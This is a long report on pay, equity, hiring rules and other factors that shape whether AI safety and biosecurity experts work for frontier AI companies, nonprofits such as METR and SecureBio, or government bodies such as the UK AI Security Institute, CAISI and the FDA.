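Company offers could also leave a nonprofit with money it can't spend. Suppose a nonprofit has five senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, so it can employ 20 people. If a company hires one of the five by offering higher pay, the nonprofit can employ only 16 and has four salaries it can't use. Its director will then truthfully tell a journalist that the problem is a shortage of people, not money, even though a higher offer caused it.

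A competing explanation for the shortage of senior people is that AI safety is a young field and few people anywhere have ten years' experience in it. Company offers would then determine where senior people work, but would not be the reason there are so few. Both explanations are probably partly right, and they call for different remedies. Retaining senior people would address losses to companies, while training more of them would address the shortage across the field.

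Junior candidates, by contrast, are plentiful. MATS says about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in its summer 2026 programme. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a hand-built dataset of over 600 alumni of nine fellowships, found that more than a tenth went on to another fellowship after their first. It presents the results as a rough indication only, but people who repeat a training programme often haven't found the job they trained for.

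The shortage of experienced evaluators may soon get worse. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require yearly audits of AI companies' safety practices and an independent assessment of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people could answer the technical questions involved. Painter is more hopeful and thinks clear rules would persuade more company employees to join METR. If he is right, some of them are now put off as much by uncertainty about the job's influence as by its pay.

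### Where trainees go

MATS reports that about 80 per cent of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10 per cent have co-founded AI safety start-ups. The first figure doesn't separate nonprofits from safety teams at frontier AI companies, the distinction that matters most here. A 2025 survey of alumni doesn't help much, because its 123 respondents skewed towards the engaged and successful and its employer categories overlap. In one cohort, everyone said they worked for an AI safety organisation, and 87 per cent also selected a frontier company.

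Trainees' goals are clearer in data on an earlier, smaller group, the MATS fellows who stayed on for an extension in spring 2024. Most hoped to join a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to do so and succeeded. By December 2024, a third were doing independent research, 22 per cent were studying for a PhD, 6 per cent worked at technical safety organisations and 17 per cent had no job.

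Most of these fellows apparently had no company offer to turn down when they went to work in the public interest, so where trainees end up is weak evidence of how they weigh mission against money. Nonprofits may also face much less competition for promising beginners than for team leaders. However, Anthropic's staff has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024, and the companies may now hire more beginners than they did.

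The MATS interviews suggest that the companies were so hard to enter partly because putting a safety method into a commercial product takes years of software experience, and the companies tend to fill those jobs with engineers they already employ. Outside candidates have a better chance at research jobs, especially if they have a specialist skill such as testing language models.

### Computing power, unreleased models and colleagues

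A safety researcher might join a company at equal pay because the work is better there. The people MATS interviewed said that nobody outside a frontier company can study how a safety fix behaves in a commercial product, where reducing harmful answers may also make the model worse at following instructions or writing code.

Access to models also affects productivity. Company researchers use models months ahead of anything the public can buy, as Frazier (2026) points out in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, an essay he wrote with Bharat Chandar of Stanford. At OpenAI, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day that the median researcher works. An academic with older models and a small computing budget may produce less than an equally able friend at OpenAI, and will be aware of the difference. MATS gives each fellow $12,000 for computing over 12 weeks, which is generous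 for a training programme but tiny compared with a frontier company's budget.

The influence of colleagues on where researchers work is harder to measure. If senior researchers are scarce and the companies employ many of them, junior researchers who want to learn have a reason to join those companies. Hiring one senior researcher at high pay could then attract several junior researchers at lower pay, and it would be impossible to separate the effects of pay and colleagues in the hiring figures.

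METR has some of these advantages without being a company. AI companies it has worked with give it free access to their models, and in June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team, which Irwin puts at six people, access similar to an employee's. This arrangement narrows the difference in access but not the difference in equity. If METR finds those six posts much easier to fill than its others, access to models must have been a large part of what drew people to the companies. Otherwise, equity is the more likely reason they went.

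A few people have moved in the other direction, from companies to outside safety work. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for independent safety research (International Business Times, *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google*, 2026). In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that the public can't see what is happening inside these companies. He wants to show that independent checks are possible. He doesn't mention pay.

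Such essays are a poor sample of researchers' motives. People who give up a company salary on principle, as Benton did, have a good reason to explain it in public, as do the two academics who never took the job, but people who stay for the shares have no reason to write about it. A survey like Scott Stern's would avoid this bias if it recorded the equity, computing power and model access that came with each offer as well as the cash. We would learn more about the effect of pay from surveying even a few dozen people with offers from both METR and a frontier company than from reading more resignation letters.

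## How do governments recruit AI experts against company offers?

Public bodies want the same senior researchers as METR does, but they can't simply offer higher salaries, because laws and finance ministries set public pay by grade and every exception needs permission. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had slightly over 20 when the legal research institute LawAI published *Building AI Surge Capacity* in November 2025. Yet American companies employ more AI security specialists than companies from any other country.

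### The American pay ceiling and its exceptions

Most white-collar federal employees are paid on the General Schedule. A personnel office assigns each job to one of 15 grades according to its duties. The recruit starts on one of the grade's ten steps, usually the lowest, and moves up with time. The government adds a percentage based on local pay levels, but the total can't exceed a ceiling tied to the pay of senior political appointees. That ceiling is $197,200 in 2026. In the San Francisco area, staff in the top grade reach it at the third step, so the other seven steps bring no raise.

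CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which merges the pay grades into broader bands. This makes it easier to start an expert on a higher salary but doesn't raise the maximum. Agencies have four main ways to make exceptions to the ordinary rules, usually with the agreement of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency.

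| Exception | What it allows | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Special rates | Higher pay for an occupation that agencies struggle to fill | The same $197,200 ceiling |
| Critical position pay | Higher pay for a single post that needs exceptional expertise | $253,100, unless the President approves more; 800 posts across the government |
| Direct hire | Appointment without ranking the candidates or giving preference to military veterans | No extra pay; the agency must show a severe shortage or a critical need |
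| Fixed-term appointment | A post that usually lasts between one and four years | No extra pay and no permanent job |

Special rates can help an agency hire a mid-career engineer, but not someone whose pay is already at the ceiling. Critical position pay allows higher salaries, but its normal limit is $32,000 below the bottom of METR's March 2026 salary range. Anthropic's average spending per employee is far above that limit, even without stock. An American agency therefore can't match even the cash part of a frontier company's offer without the President's approval.

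### Britain's technical allowance

The UK institute pays an ordinary civil service salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which its careers page describes as part of normal pay. The amounts below come from an April 2025 job advertisement, *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*.

| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £29,280–£39,280 | £65,000–£75,000 |
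| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

At level 7 the allowance is larger than the base salary, but it doesn't count towards the pension. The government contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary, or about £19,900 a year at level 7. If the allowance counted, the contribution would be about £42,000.

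The allowance has roughly doubled what the institute can pay, but its pay bands have not kept up with the market. A 2024 advertisement from the institute (AISI) offered £85,000 to £135,000 for levels 4 to 6, and its 2026 advertisement, *Research Engineer*, gives the same range. Over the same two years, METR raised its minimum pay for engineers by more than half. At $1.30 to the pound, AISI's top package is worth $188,500, which is $97,000 less than METR's minimum. In 2025, OpenAI's British subsidiary spent more than five times AISI's top package per employee on wages and salaries alone.

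The institute also needed a faster way to hire. British civil service posts normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition. Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains how the regulator relaxed that rule:

1. The institute's parent department argued that it had to build the team quickly and that the rest of government lacked the necessary skills.
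2. The Commission used its legal power to exempt some appointments from open competition. It approved a small class of posts, with conditions on the type of role and the method of selection.
3. The institute tested candidates in several technical and behavioural interviews and reported on how it used the exemption.
4. After monitoring the results, the Commission allowed more exempt appointments and extended the method to other organisations.

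According to the Commission, candidates in this market expect to start work a week after applying. It doesn't report that the institute achieved this, which would be difficult with up to two skills tests and four interviews. The 2024 posts were also temporary, lasting 12 to 24 months, so a researcher who left a permanent job for one of them gave up job security as well as pay.

Nationality is less of an obstacle in Britain than in the United States. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, and some roles need no security vetting. Standard security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, an advertisement for a role at the top two levels, requires standard clearance and a willingness to undergo vetting for the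 highest, so a researcher who had just moved from California couldn't take the job at any salary.

### Who joins the British institute, and who leaves

The institute has hired some people who had excellent alternatives. The Harvard-educated computer scientist who leads its red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, chose it over a technology job in San Francisco. Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming the institute's chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he says that coordination is important and short of resources. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) conclude in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has brought top technical talent into government despite its lower salaries.

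The institute offers several things that draw researchers to companies, including plenty of computing power and access to frontier models before their release. It also lets staff publish their research and choose what to study without pressure to ship a product. Companies offer the models and computing power too, so those can't fully explain why researchers choose the institute.

Keeping senior staff may be harder than attracting them. The careers page now describes Irving as the former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as the former research director. In September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, the chief technology officer, would give up her full-time roles for personal reasons. She kept a part-time role and took a visiting fellowship at Stanford. In October, AISI's *Current openings*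 listed eight roles, but at least four were invitations to express interest, including one for research director.

None of these departures shows that a company outbid the government. The best evidence that the institute is worried about pay is its advertisement for a Pay and Reward Lead, which describes work on technical allowances and retention as a top priority for AISI's director and chief technical officer. The post pays £44,620, about £20,000 less than the most junior technical researcher earns.

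### Contract grades at the EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. When it first advertised for technology specialists, in March 2024, it offered contract agent posts in function group IV, the group for graduate-level work. EU staff regulations set the salary by grade and step, based on education and experience, and have no equivalent of the British allowance. These contracts can last no more than six years.

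The Office can also hire a senior scientist as a temporary agent on the higher scale for administrators, or borrow an expert from a national government that keeps paying the salary. EU staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, and most of those who move country for the job receive an extra 16 per cent of basic pay. Their take-home pay therefore compares better with a company's than their gross pay does, but it is still far below a frontier company's total compensation.

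The Commission expected the first specialists to start in the autumn of 2024, about six months after it advertised the jobs. It planned a total staff of more than 140, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, so the total doesn't show how many people can test a frontier model. Recruits must normally be citizens of an EU country, which rules out most American and British researchers whatever the salary.

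### A test of higher pay: the Cyber Talent Management System

The US Department of Homeland Security has already tried paying technical experts more than the General Schedule allows. In 2014 Congress let it create a separate personnel system for cybersecurity staff. The department's rule establishing it, *Cybersecurity Talent Management System* (2021), replaced the usual grades with the department's own method of valuing work, studying the labour market and setting salaries. The normal salary limit was the Vice President's pay, then $255,800, which was 48 per cent above the General Schedule's maximum of $172,500. Exceptional recruits could get up to $332,100.

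The department also made it easier to apply and tested aptitude instead of relying on credentials. Hiring began in November 2021, with a target of 150 people in the first fiscal year.

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | 1 hire |
| August 2022 | 4 hires |
| April 2023 | 80 hires |
| About 2024 | 345 job offers made, 189 people employed |

*Almost No One Has Been Hired Through DHS' Much-Hyped Cyber Talent Program* (Defense One, 2022) found from internal documents that the Department of Homeland Security had met less than 3 per cent of its hiring target by August 2022, with a month of the fiscal year left. A department official told Government Executive (2022) that few people in the country could do some of this work at an expert level and that many employers wanted them.

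The later figures suggest that slow administration mattered more than the pay limits. Hires rose from 4 to 80 in the eight months after August 2022, without a comparable change in those limits. According to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023), the head of the department's cybersecurity agency called fitting the new system into the organisation "a real project". ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program* reports that Hysen, the department's chief information officer, later admitted that it had taken too long to start hiring. But large technology companies also laid off many workers in late 2022, which probably made candidates easier to find.

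Of the 345 people who received an offer, 189 were working for the department, so at least 55 per cent accepted. The other 156 may have refused, failed a security check, still been waiting to start or already left. The department had no comparable jobs at ordinary pay, so nobody can say how many of the 189 would have come for less. The slow first year doesn't prove that higher pay failed, because most potential recruits never received an offer.

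The same department's cybersecurity agency also paid staff extra to stay. FedScoop's *DHS watchdog finds mismanagement in critical cyber talent program* reports that an inspector general found some of this retention pay went to employees without critical cybersecurity skills. Being allowed to pay more is of limited use if an agency can't identify which of its employees a company would want to hire.

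### Tech Force reached half its target

In December 2025 the Trump administration launched the US Tech Force to bring 1,000 early-career technologists into government for two years each. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) handles the applications, assesses candidates once, and gives participating agencies a shared list of those who qualify (Federal News Network, *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates*, 2026). Each agency then chooses people from the list instead of running its own competition.

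Scott Kupor, OPM's director, had said that all 1,000 Tech Force hires might be in place by the end of March 2026. By May, Tech Force had hired 180 to 200 people, but only 10 had started work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). About 60 had started by June. On 17 November, Kupor said Tech Force had about 500 engineers, half its goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

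The May figures make it unusually easy to distinguish the effects of slow administration from those of low pay. About 19 out of every 20 people hired had not started work, and a higher salary would have done little to speed up their paperwork. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained of lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security programme for cloud services, wrote in a post that the preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult. The government temporarily put him on leave afterwards.

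Tech Force is still large by federal standards. LawAI's *US Tech Force* compares it with the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge, which hired about 250 people in a year, and the US Digital Corps, whose 2024 group had 70 fellows. Tech Force is less useful for judging whether the government can compete for senior AI researchers, because it mainly recruits early-career software and data engineers. More than 20 technology companies are helping to recruit and manage them, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025), and some are lending managers to the programme. Companies would be less likely to help if the government were seriously competing for their best people.

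### Clearances, citizenship and company shares

LawAI found that even the faster federal hiring methods routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance usually adds several more months, and access to the most sensitive intelligence can take from six months to over a year. In September 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The agency had already selected them, but some would presumably take other jobs while they waited, and a company that can hire in a week can win such candidates without offering more money.

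Only American citizens can get the clearances that much of this work requires. That excludes many of the best candidates, since most AI specialists with doctorates in the United States were born abroad and many are not citizens. Rules on past drug use disqualify or discourage others. LawAI also found that hiring managers often don't know enough about AI to recognise a good candidate, especially one without an advanced degree.

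Company shares are a more expensive obstacle. Federal conflict-of-interest rules limit officials' work on matters that affect their own investments, so a researcher who owns shares in a frontier company may have to sell them before working on AI policy. An engineer who sold $1 million of Anthropic shares to take a four-month government post at the federal pay ceiling would earn about $66,000. If the shares then rose by 20 per cent, the engineer would miss a gain of $200,000, about three times that salary. Raising the salary by a tenth would offset less than $7,000 of the missed gain.

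### Dismissals and politics

Departures have undone much of the government's recruitment since 2025. The Trump administration pushed almost 20,000 technology employees out of their government jobs before it launched Tech Force, Nextgov/FCW reports. Tech Force has brought in 500 people, about one for every forty pushed out. The Department of Homeland Security hired roughly 50 people for its AI Corps in a 2024 recruitment drive, but a number of them have since resigned or accepted the administration's offer of paid departure.

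Journalists reported in February 2025 that managers at NIST were preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary staff. The institute dismissed around 70 the following month. Probationary employees are generally in their first year or two in a post, so such cuts fall on people the agency has just recruited. Higher salaries wouldn't have saved their jobs, and the threat of another round of dismissals could make future candidates ask for more pay.

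CAISI's difficulties in 2026 were mostly political. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director, but then dropped him. An official said the department had decided to go in a different direction (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that he was dropped because the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. Burns had been willing to take the government's pay, but he apparently lost the job because of the experience that made him a valuable recruit.

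His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the head of NIST became acting director and that the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent one within weeks. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November CAISI, which the administration has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

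The same article puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. At Anthropic's average cost of $1.28 million per employee, the whole budget would pay for fewer than eight people. So even if Congress removed the pay ceiling, CAISI could not hire many researchers at company rates. A bill in Congress would give the centre a legal basis and slightly more money, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* suggests the added stability might help it attract staff. That seems plausible, since a candidate can't put much value on the centre's public mission if it may lose its director or its independence within months.

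Low pay probably still deters candidates who don't appear in these records. A researcher who looks at the federal pay scale and never applies isn't counted as a refusal, clearance delay or dismissal. LawAI's interviewees described trouble recruiting and keeping staff, but interviews can't show how many of the people who never applied would have come for a higher salary.

### Calling on outside experts in a crisis

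LawAI assumes that the federal government won't employ most of the AI experts it may need. It looked at where American citizens who could identify and respond to AI threats to national security work, and found the most in private companies, with hundreds at the frontier AI companies alone. Others work independently or at universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres such as RAND and MITRE, which are private organisations that work mainly for the government. LawAI relied on interviews and public information, and didn't try to count the people in each group.

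Each group has a different drawback in an emergency. Company researchers know the newest systems but own shares and earn far more than the government pays. Many academics lack citizenship or experience of urgent operations. Nonprofit researchers expect less money, but there are few of them. Staff at the federally funded centres are more likely to have clearances already. LawAI considers them the easiest to call on, but too few for a large crisis.

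The existing legal routes have limits. One lets the government borrow staff and share their cost with the home employer, but it excludes for-profit companies. A second admits company experts but bars them from doing the work of regular employees. A third allows a wider range of work but has no way to share the cost.

LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps, modelled partly on the military reserves. The government would choose and clear specialists in advance, train with them regularly, and call them up in a crisis. They would return to their ordinary jobs afterwards, with legal protections similar to those of military reservists. Smaller proposals include keeping contractors on call and creating a hiring route specifically for AI security experts.

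A reserve would avoid most of the cost of matching company pay. Employing 200 experts at Anthropic's average cost per employee would cost $256 million a year. Paying them at the same daily rate for ten days of training would cost about $10 million, assuming a 260-day working year. Costs would rise only during a call-up.

A serious AI emergency might begin at one of the companies that employ the reservists. That company would need its security staff most just when the government called them up, and any who held its shares would have a financial interest in the investigation's findings. The government could exclude that company's staff and rely on experts from rival companies, but they would have conflicts of interest too. Reservists from universities, nonprofits and federally funded centres would have fewer conflicts but less recent knowledge of the systems involved.

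The reserve also wouldn't staff CAISI's everyday testing. LawAI leaves open how the government could hire more permanent staff to prevent such crises, and calls further research on this urgent.

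## Who bids against public and nonprofit employers for biosecurity experts?

Drug and biotechnology firms pay biologists more than public-interest employers do, usually by tens of thousands of dollars a year. In AI, the difference is often hundreds of thousands. Drug firms have little use for biosecurity policy specialists, but frontier AI companies want them, along with virologists and microbiologists, and offer two or three times a nonprofit's salary, not counting any equity.

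### What life scientists earn in each sector

The US National Science Foundation surveys people with doctorates in science and engineering. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Median annual salary of U.S. residing full-time employed doctoral scientists and engineers* gives the results for 2023.

| Field of doctorate | Business | Universities | Nonprofits | Federal government |
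|---|---|---|---|---|
| All life sciences | $168,000 | $100,000 | $129,000 | $139,000 |
| Microbiology and immunology | $173,000 | $100,000 | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Cell and molecular biology | $169,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 | $167,000 |
| Political science and government | $174,000 | $101,000 | $159,000 | $156,000 |
| Computer and information sciences | $212,000 | $119,000 | $159,000 | $175,000 |

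The median life scientist in the federal government earns 17 per cent less than the median in business. That is close to the pay cut Scott Stern found biologists would accept for the freedom to do science, so a federal agency that offers it can compete. A university, where the median is 40 per cent below that in business, needs people who care about academic life much more than Stern's average biologist did. Some of these differences may reflect age and seniority, because the survey behind the pay figures doesn't compare offers made to the same person.

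Computer scientists in business earn 21 per cent more than those in the federal government, the same premium as for life scientists. The survey therefore provides no evidence that AI is a special case. However, it covers salary but not equity, and a median barely reflects the pay of the small group who work for frontier AI companies. Biotechnology start-ups often give shares too, so the table also understates what some biologists earn in business.

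The federal pay ceiling matters less in biology than in AI. At $197,200 in 2026, it is well above the 2023 median business salary for every life science in the table. Under the ordinary rules, an agency can match a typical drug company salary if it can place the recruit in a high enough grade, but it can't match the pay of a star scientist or a senior physician.

### Laboratory scientists and policy specialists

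Biosecurity experts have very different job options depending on their field. A virologist who studies how pathogens spread between hosts could work on vaccines for a drug company. A computational biologist who searches sewage samples for unfamiliar viruses could analyse genetic data for almost any biotechnology firm. Companies that make DNA to order need molecular biologists, as well as software that checks whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous pathogen.

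Regulation affects how many biosecurity experts DNA companies need. A 2024 federal policy was meant to make them screen their customers, but the Trump administration ordered a new version by August 2025. A year after that deadline, the new version had not appeared, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). Without a firm rule, a company that spends heavily on screening staff has higher costs than a rival that doesn't.

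Policy specialists know the treaty on biological weapons, the rules for risky experiments or how health agencies respond to outbreaks. A drug company may employ a few people to follow regulation that affects its products, but it earns nothing from better rules for everyone else's laboratories. The survey can't measure this market directly. Its nearest category is political science, where the business median is $18,000 above the federal one. The standard errors of these medians are $19,000 and $10,500, so the true difference could easily be zero, and most political scientists in business presumably don't work on anything like biosecurity.

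Many biosecurity experts began in the laboratory and moved into policy later. They could still take a drug company job for a while, but their prospects there get worse as their technical skills become outdated. A nonprofit that hires a biologist into a policy role may therefore face strong competition from industry in the first few years and much less after ten years.

### What biosecurity nonprofits offer

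SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, builds systems to detect new pathogens early and tests what AI models can do in biology. It offered $130,000 to $150,000 for a *Metagenomics Scientist* to analyse genetic material from wastewater and nasal swabs, a vacancy that closed in February 2026. Its *Genomic Biosecurity Scientist* post pays $110,000 to $140,000, with possible exceptions for outstanding candidates. The more senior *NAO Head of Biosecurity Response* post pays $130,000 to $170,000, while the more junior *Senior Research Associate* post pays $90,000 to $100,000 for laboratory work.

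The salary midpoint for the metagenomics scientist is $140,000, the same as the federal median for microbiologists and $33,000 below the business median. The gap with business is modest, especially as the post comes with healthcare, at least 12 weeks of paid parental leave and a pension contribution of up to 4 per cent of salary. But Cambridge is a centre of the biotechnology industry, and local firms may pay more than the national median.

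Universities pay less. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, one of the best-known biosecurity research groups, is in the university's School of Public Health. Johns Hopkins University's *Biostatistician/Modeler (Epidemiology)* (2026) offered $55,800 to $97,600 for a post in another department of that school. At the centre, the range for a communications officer was $62,900 to $110,100, according to PR News' *Communications Officer* listing. The modelling job may not require a doctorate, so it isn't directly comparable to SecureBio's scientist posts. But a modeller at the midpoint of the Johns Hopkins range, $76,700, could get a large raise by moving to a nonprofit, without going into industry.

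SecureBio's pay looks weakest where its work overlaps with AI. Its *Software Engineer, AI Safety and Biosecurity* position, a remote job building tests of AI models, offered $70,000 to $115,000 in 2025. METR's advertised minimum the following March was about two and a half times the top of that range. METR may expect much more experience, but an engineer qualified for both jobs has a strong financial reason to choose METR. SecureBio could therefore lose that person even if no company made an offer.

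### The Food and Drug Administration gets power to pay more

For decades, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has competed with drug companies for the physicians, chemists and microbiologists it needs to judge whether medicines and vaccines are safe. Its experience is the best record of what happens when a public employer in the life sciences is allowed to raise pay.

In 2018 the FDA reported that ten of its most important occupations paid at least 20 per cent less than the private-sector average. *FDA Workforce* (2022), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, cites this figure and a 2007 internal FDA finding that turnover in key scientific areas was twice that of other government agencies.

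The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in December 2016, lets the FDA appoint scientific, technical and professional staff directly, without a public advertisement or the usual ranking of candidates. It also lets the agency set its own pay scale for people who work on medical products. By January 2021, non-executive staff on this scale could earn up to $235,553 in the Washington area, 37 per cent more than the General Schedule's maximum of $172,500. The highest executive salary was $400,000, about double the ordinary limit.

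The law also eased hiring obstacles unrelated to pay. Under the old rules, a pharmacologist with an excellent doctoral record could be ruled out for having too few undergraduate chemistry credits. The FDA can now write its own job descriptions and count research experience instead.

The FDA was slow to use these powers. Early on, it had made about 80 appointments and the office that reviews new drugs was still badly short of staff, according to Citeline's *US FDA Expands 'Cures' Hiring Authority To Fill Variety Of Open Positions*. By autumn 2020, 379 people were on the new pay scale. A year later there were 1,150, about 6 per cent of the workforce. An earlier FDA analysis had found that most of those on the scale already worked for the agency, so the FDA was using the money largely to keep people and to reward those who became supervisors.

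The new salaries narrowed the gap with industry but did not close it. Using 2019 data, the FDA found that the midpoint salary for a supervisory lawyer in the top non-executive band was 10 per cent below the market median. The gap was larger at higher levels. Congress had raised the maximum the FDA could pay one person, but the centre that regulates vaccines still had to fund the salaries from its existing budget. It limited how many people it moved to the new scale because it doubted it could afford their salaries in later years.

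### What happened to vacancies

Vacancies at the FDA's drug review centre fell from more than 900 in May 2016 to 650 in July 2017, according to RAPS (2018), a professional society for regulatory staff. Something other than the Cures Act must have caused the fall, because the FDA was still designing its new pay scale under the Act when those figures came out.

Retention improved after 2018, when some staff had begun to move to the new scale. FDA officials told GAO that this showed the powers were working, but conceded that the pandemic might have helped, because economic uncertainty made people cautious about leaving and the agency allowed as much remote work as possible. The FDA had no measures that could separate the effect of the powers from that of the pandemic. It could, for example, have compared how long similar employees stayed on each scale, or how quickly each hiring method filled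 a post.

Higher pay in some parts of the agency also drew staff from others. According to Government Executive (2022), consultants found that uneven use of the new powers was contributing to a belief that FDA centres were poaching each other's staff. The belief had some basis, because drug inspectors, who check factories in the United States and abroad, initially had no general access to the higher pay scale, and some left for FDA centres that offered it.

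GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) reports that the FDA hired 105 people into its main pool of about 230 inspector posts between October 2021 and June 2024, and lost the same number. Of those who left the pool, 61 per cent took other jobs at the FDA, 29 per cent left the agency and 10 per cent retired. About 30 people therefore left the FDA for reasons other than retirement, or around 11 a year. That is less than 5 per cent of the posts each year, and some of those 30 may not have gone to industry.

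Officials named travel as the biggest cause of departures, followed by pay. Inspectors spend between a quarter and three quarters of their time travelling. One spent 41 hours in transit to reach an inspection in China. Among those who transferred to other FDA centres, at least 29 per cent got a raise, which averaged 30 per cent, but at least 42 per cent moved for the same salary. The second group must have wanted something other than more money, probably less travel.

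In the 2024 fiscal year the FDA began hiring most new inspectors on the Cures Act pay scale. This raised maximum pay only slightly at these grades, by about $1,450 (2 per cent) for beginners and nearly $10,700 (6 per cent) for the most senior inspectors. According to RAPS, vacancies across all the inspection groups rose from 25 in November 2021 to 55 in 2022 and 73 in 2023, then fell to 51 by June 2024. Turnover in the main pool was 22 per cent in each of the previous two fiscal years and 13 per cent in the first nine months of fiscal 2024, an annual rate of about 17 per cent. The timing suggests that higher pay may have helped, but raises this small are unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

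A separate group of FDA inspectors, who check clinical research, kept leaving despite better financial incentives and help with student loans, according to CenterWatch's *Retention of BIMO Investigators a Major Inspection Issue for FDA*. More might have left without the incentives. GAO recommended that the FDA find out whether the payments worked, and the agency agreed.

The FDA's record shows that people who leave a post don't always go to industry. Most inspectors who left their posts stayed with the same employer, and many moved without a raise. The record can't show what a very large pay rise would do, because the FDA gave one to only a small part of its workforce and never measured the result. FDA reviewers also aren't typical biosecurity experts. A drug company has a particular reason to want someone who knows how the agency judges its applications, so competition for reviewers may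 be fiercer than for scientists who monitor wastewater.

### Title 42 pay

American health agencies could make exceptions to the ordinary pay scale before the Cures Act. The best known exceptions come from Title 42 of the US Code, which covers public health. Title 42 contains several pay schemes with very different limits, though people often refer to them collectively as "Title 42 pay". GAO's 2022 audit lists those in use at the FDA in October 2021.

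- Senior science managers and advisers could earn up to $400,000. These are specialists whose work ranks above the top General Schedule grade but who don't belong to the government's executive service.
- Members of the Senior Biomedical Research and Biomedical Product Assessment Service, a small corps of leading scientists, could also earn up to $400,000.
- Officers of the Public Health Service Commissioned Corps, a uniformed service of health professionals, could earn up to $328,484.
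- Service and staff fellows, who are promising scientists on temporary appointments, could earn no more than $170,800, the same limit that GAO lists for ordinary staff.

The fellowships help an agency hire a young scientist without the full civil service process, but they don't help it match a high offer. The senior routes do help with that, and a $400,000 salary is more than twice the median for microbiologists in business. But few people get such a salary, as each of the two routes that offer it covered less than 1 per cent of the FDA's workforce.

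The Cures Act expanded the biomedical research service from 500 places to 2,000 and opened it to some scientists with only a master's degree. RAPS reported that when GAO looked into the change, the Department of Health and Human Services had issued the regulations but hadn't yet used the new powers to recruit or keep any biomedical research scientists. The Department of Homeland Security's cyber programme also had permission to pay more well before it hired anyone.

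### Frontier AI companies want biologists too

An AI model that can help design a vaccine might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Frontier AI companies therefore hire biologists to find out what their models can do and to stop people misusing them. In Empllo's *Biological Safety Research Scientist* listing, Anthropic asks for a doctorate in a field such as virology, microbiology or computational biology. The recruit designs tests of the models, helps engineers train safety systems and looks for ways around those systems. SecureBio's AI group does similar testing from outside the companies.

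OpenAI advertised the highest salary, for a research lead for chemical and biological risk. *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?* (Konrad, 2026) put it at more than $460,000 plus equity. The job posting, *Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk* (OpenAI, 2025), first appeared in September 2025 and was still open in March 2026, so OpenAI hadn't filled the job quickly even at that salary. It may have been waiting for an unusual candidate who had deep knowledge of dangerous biology and could also run AI research.

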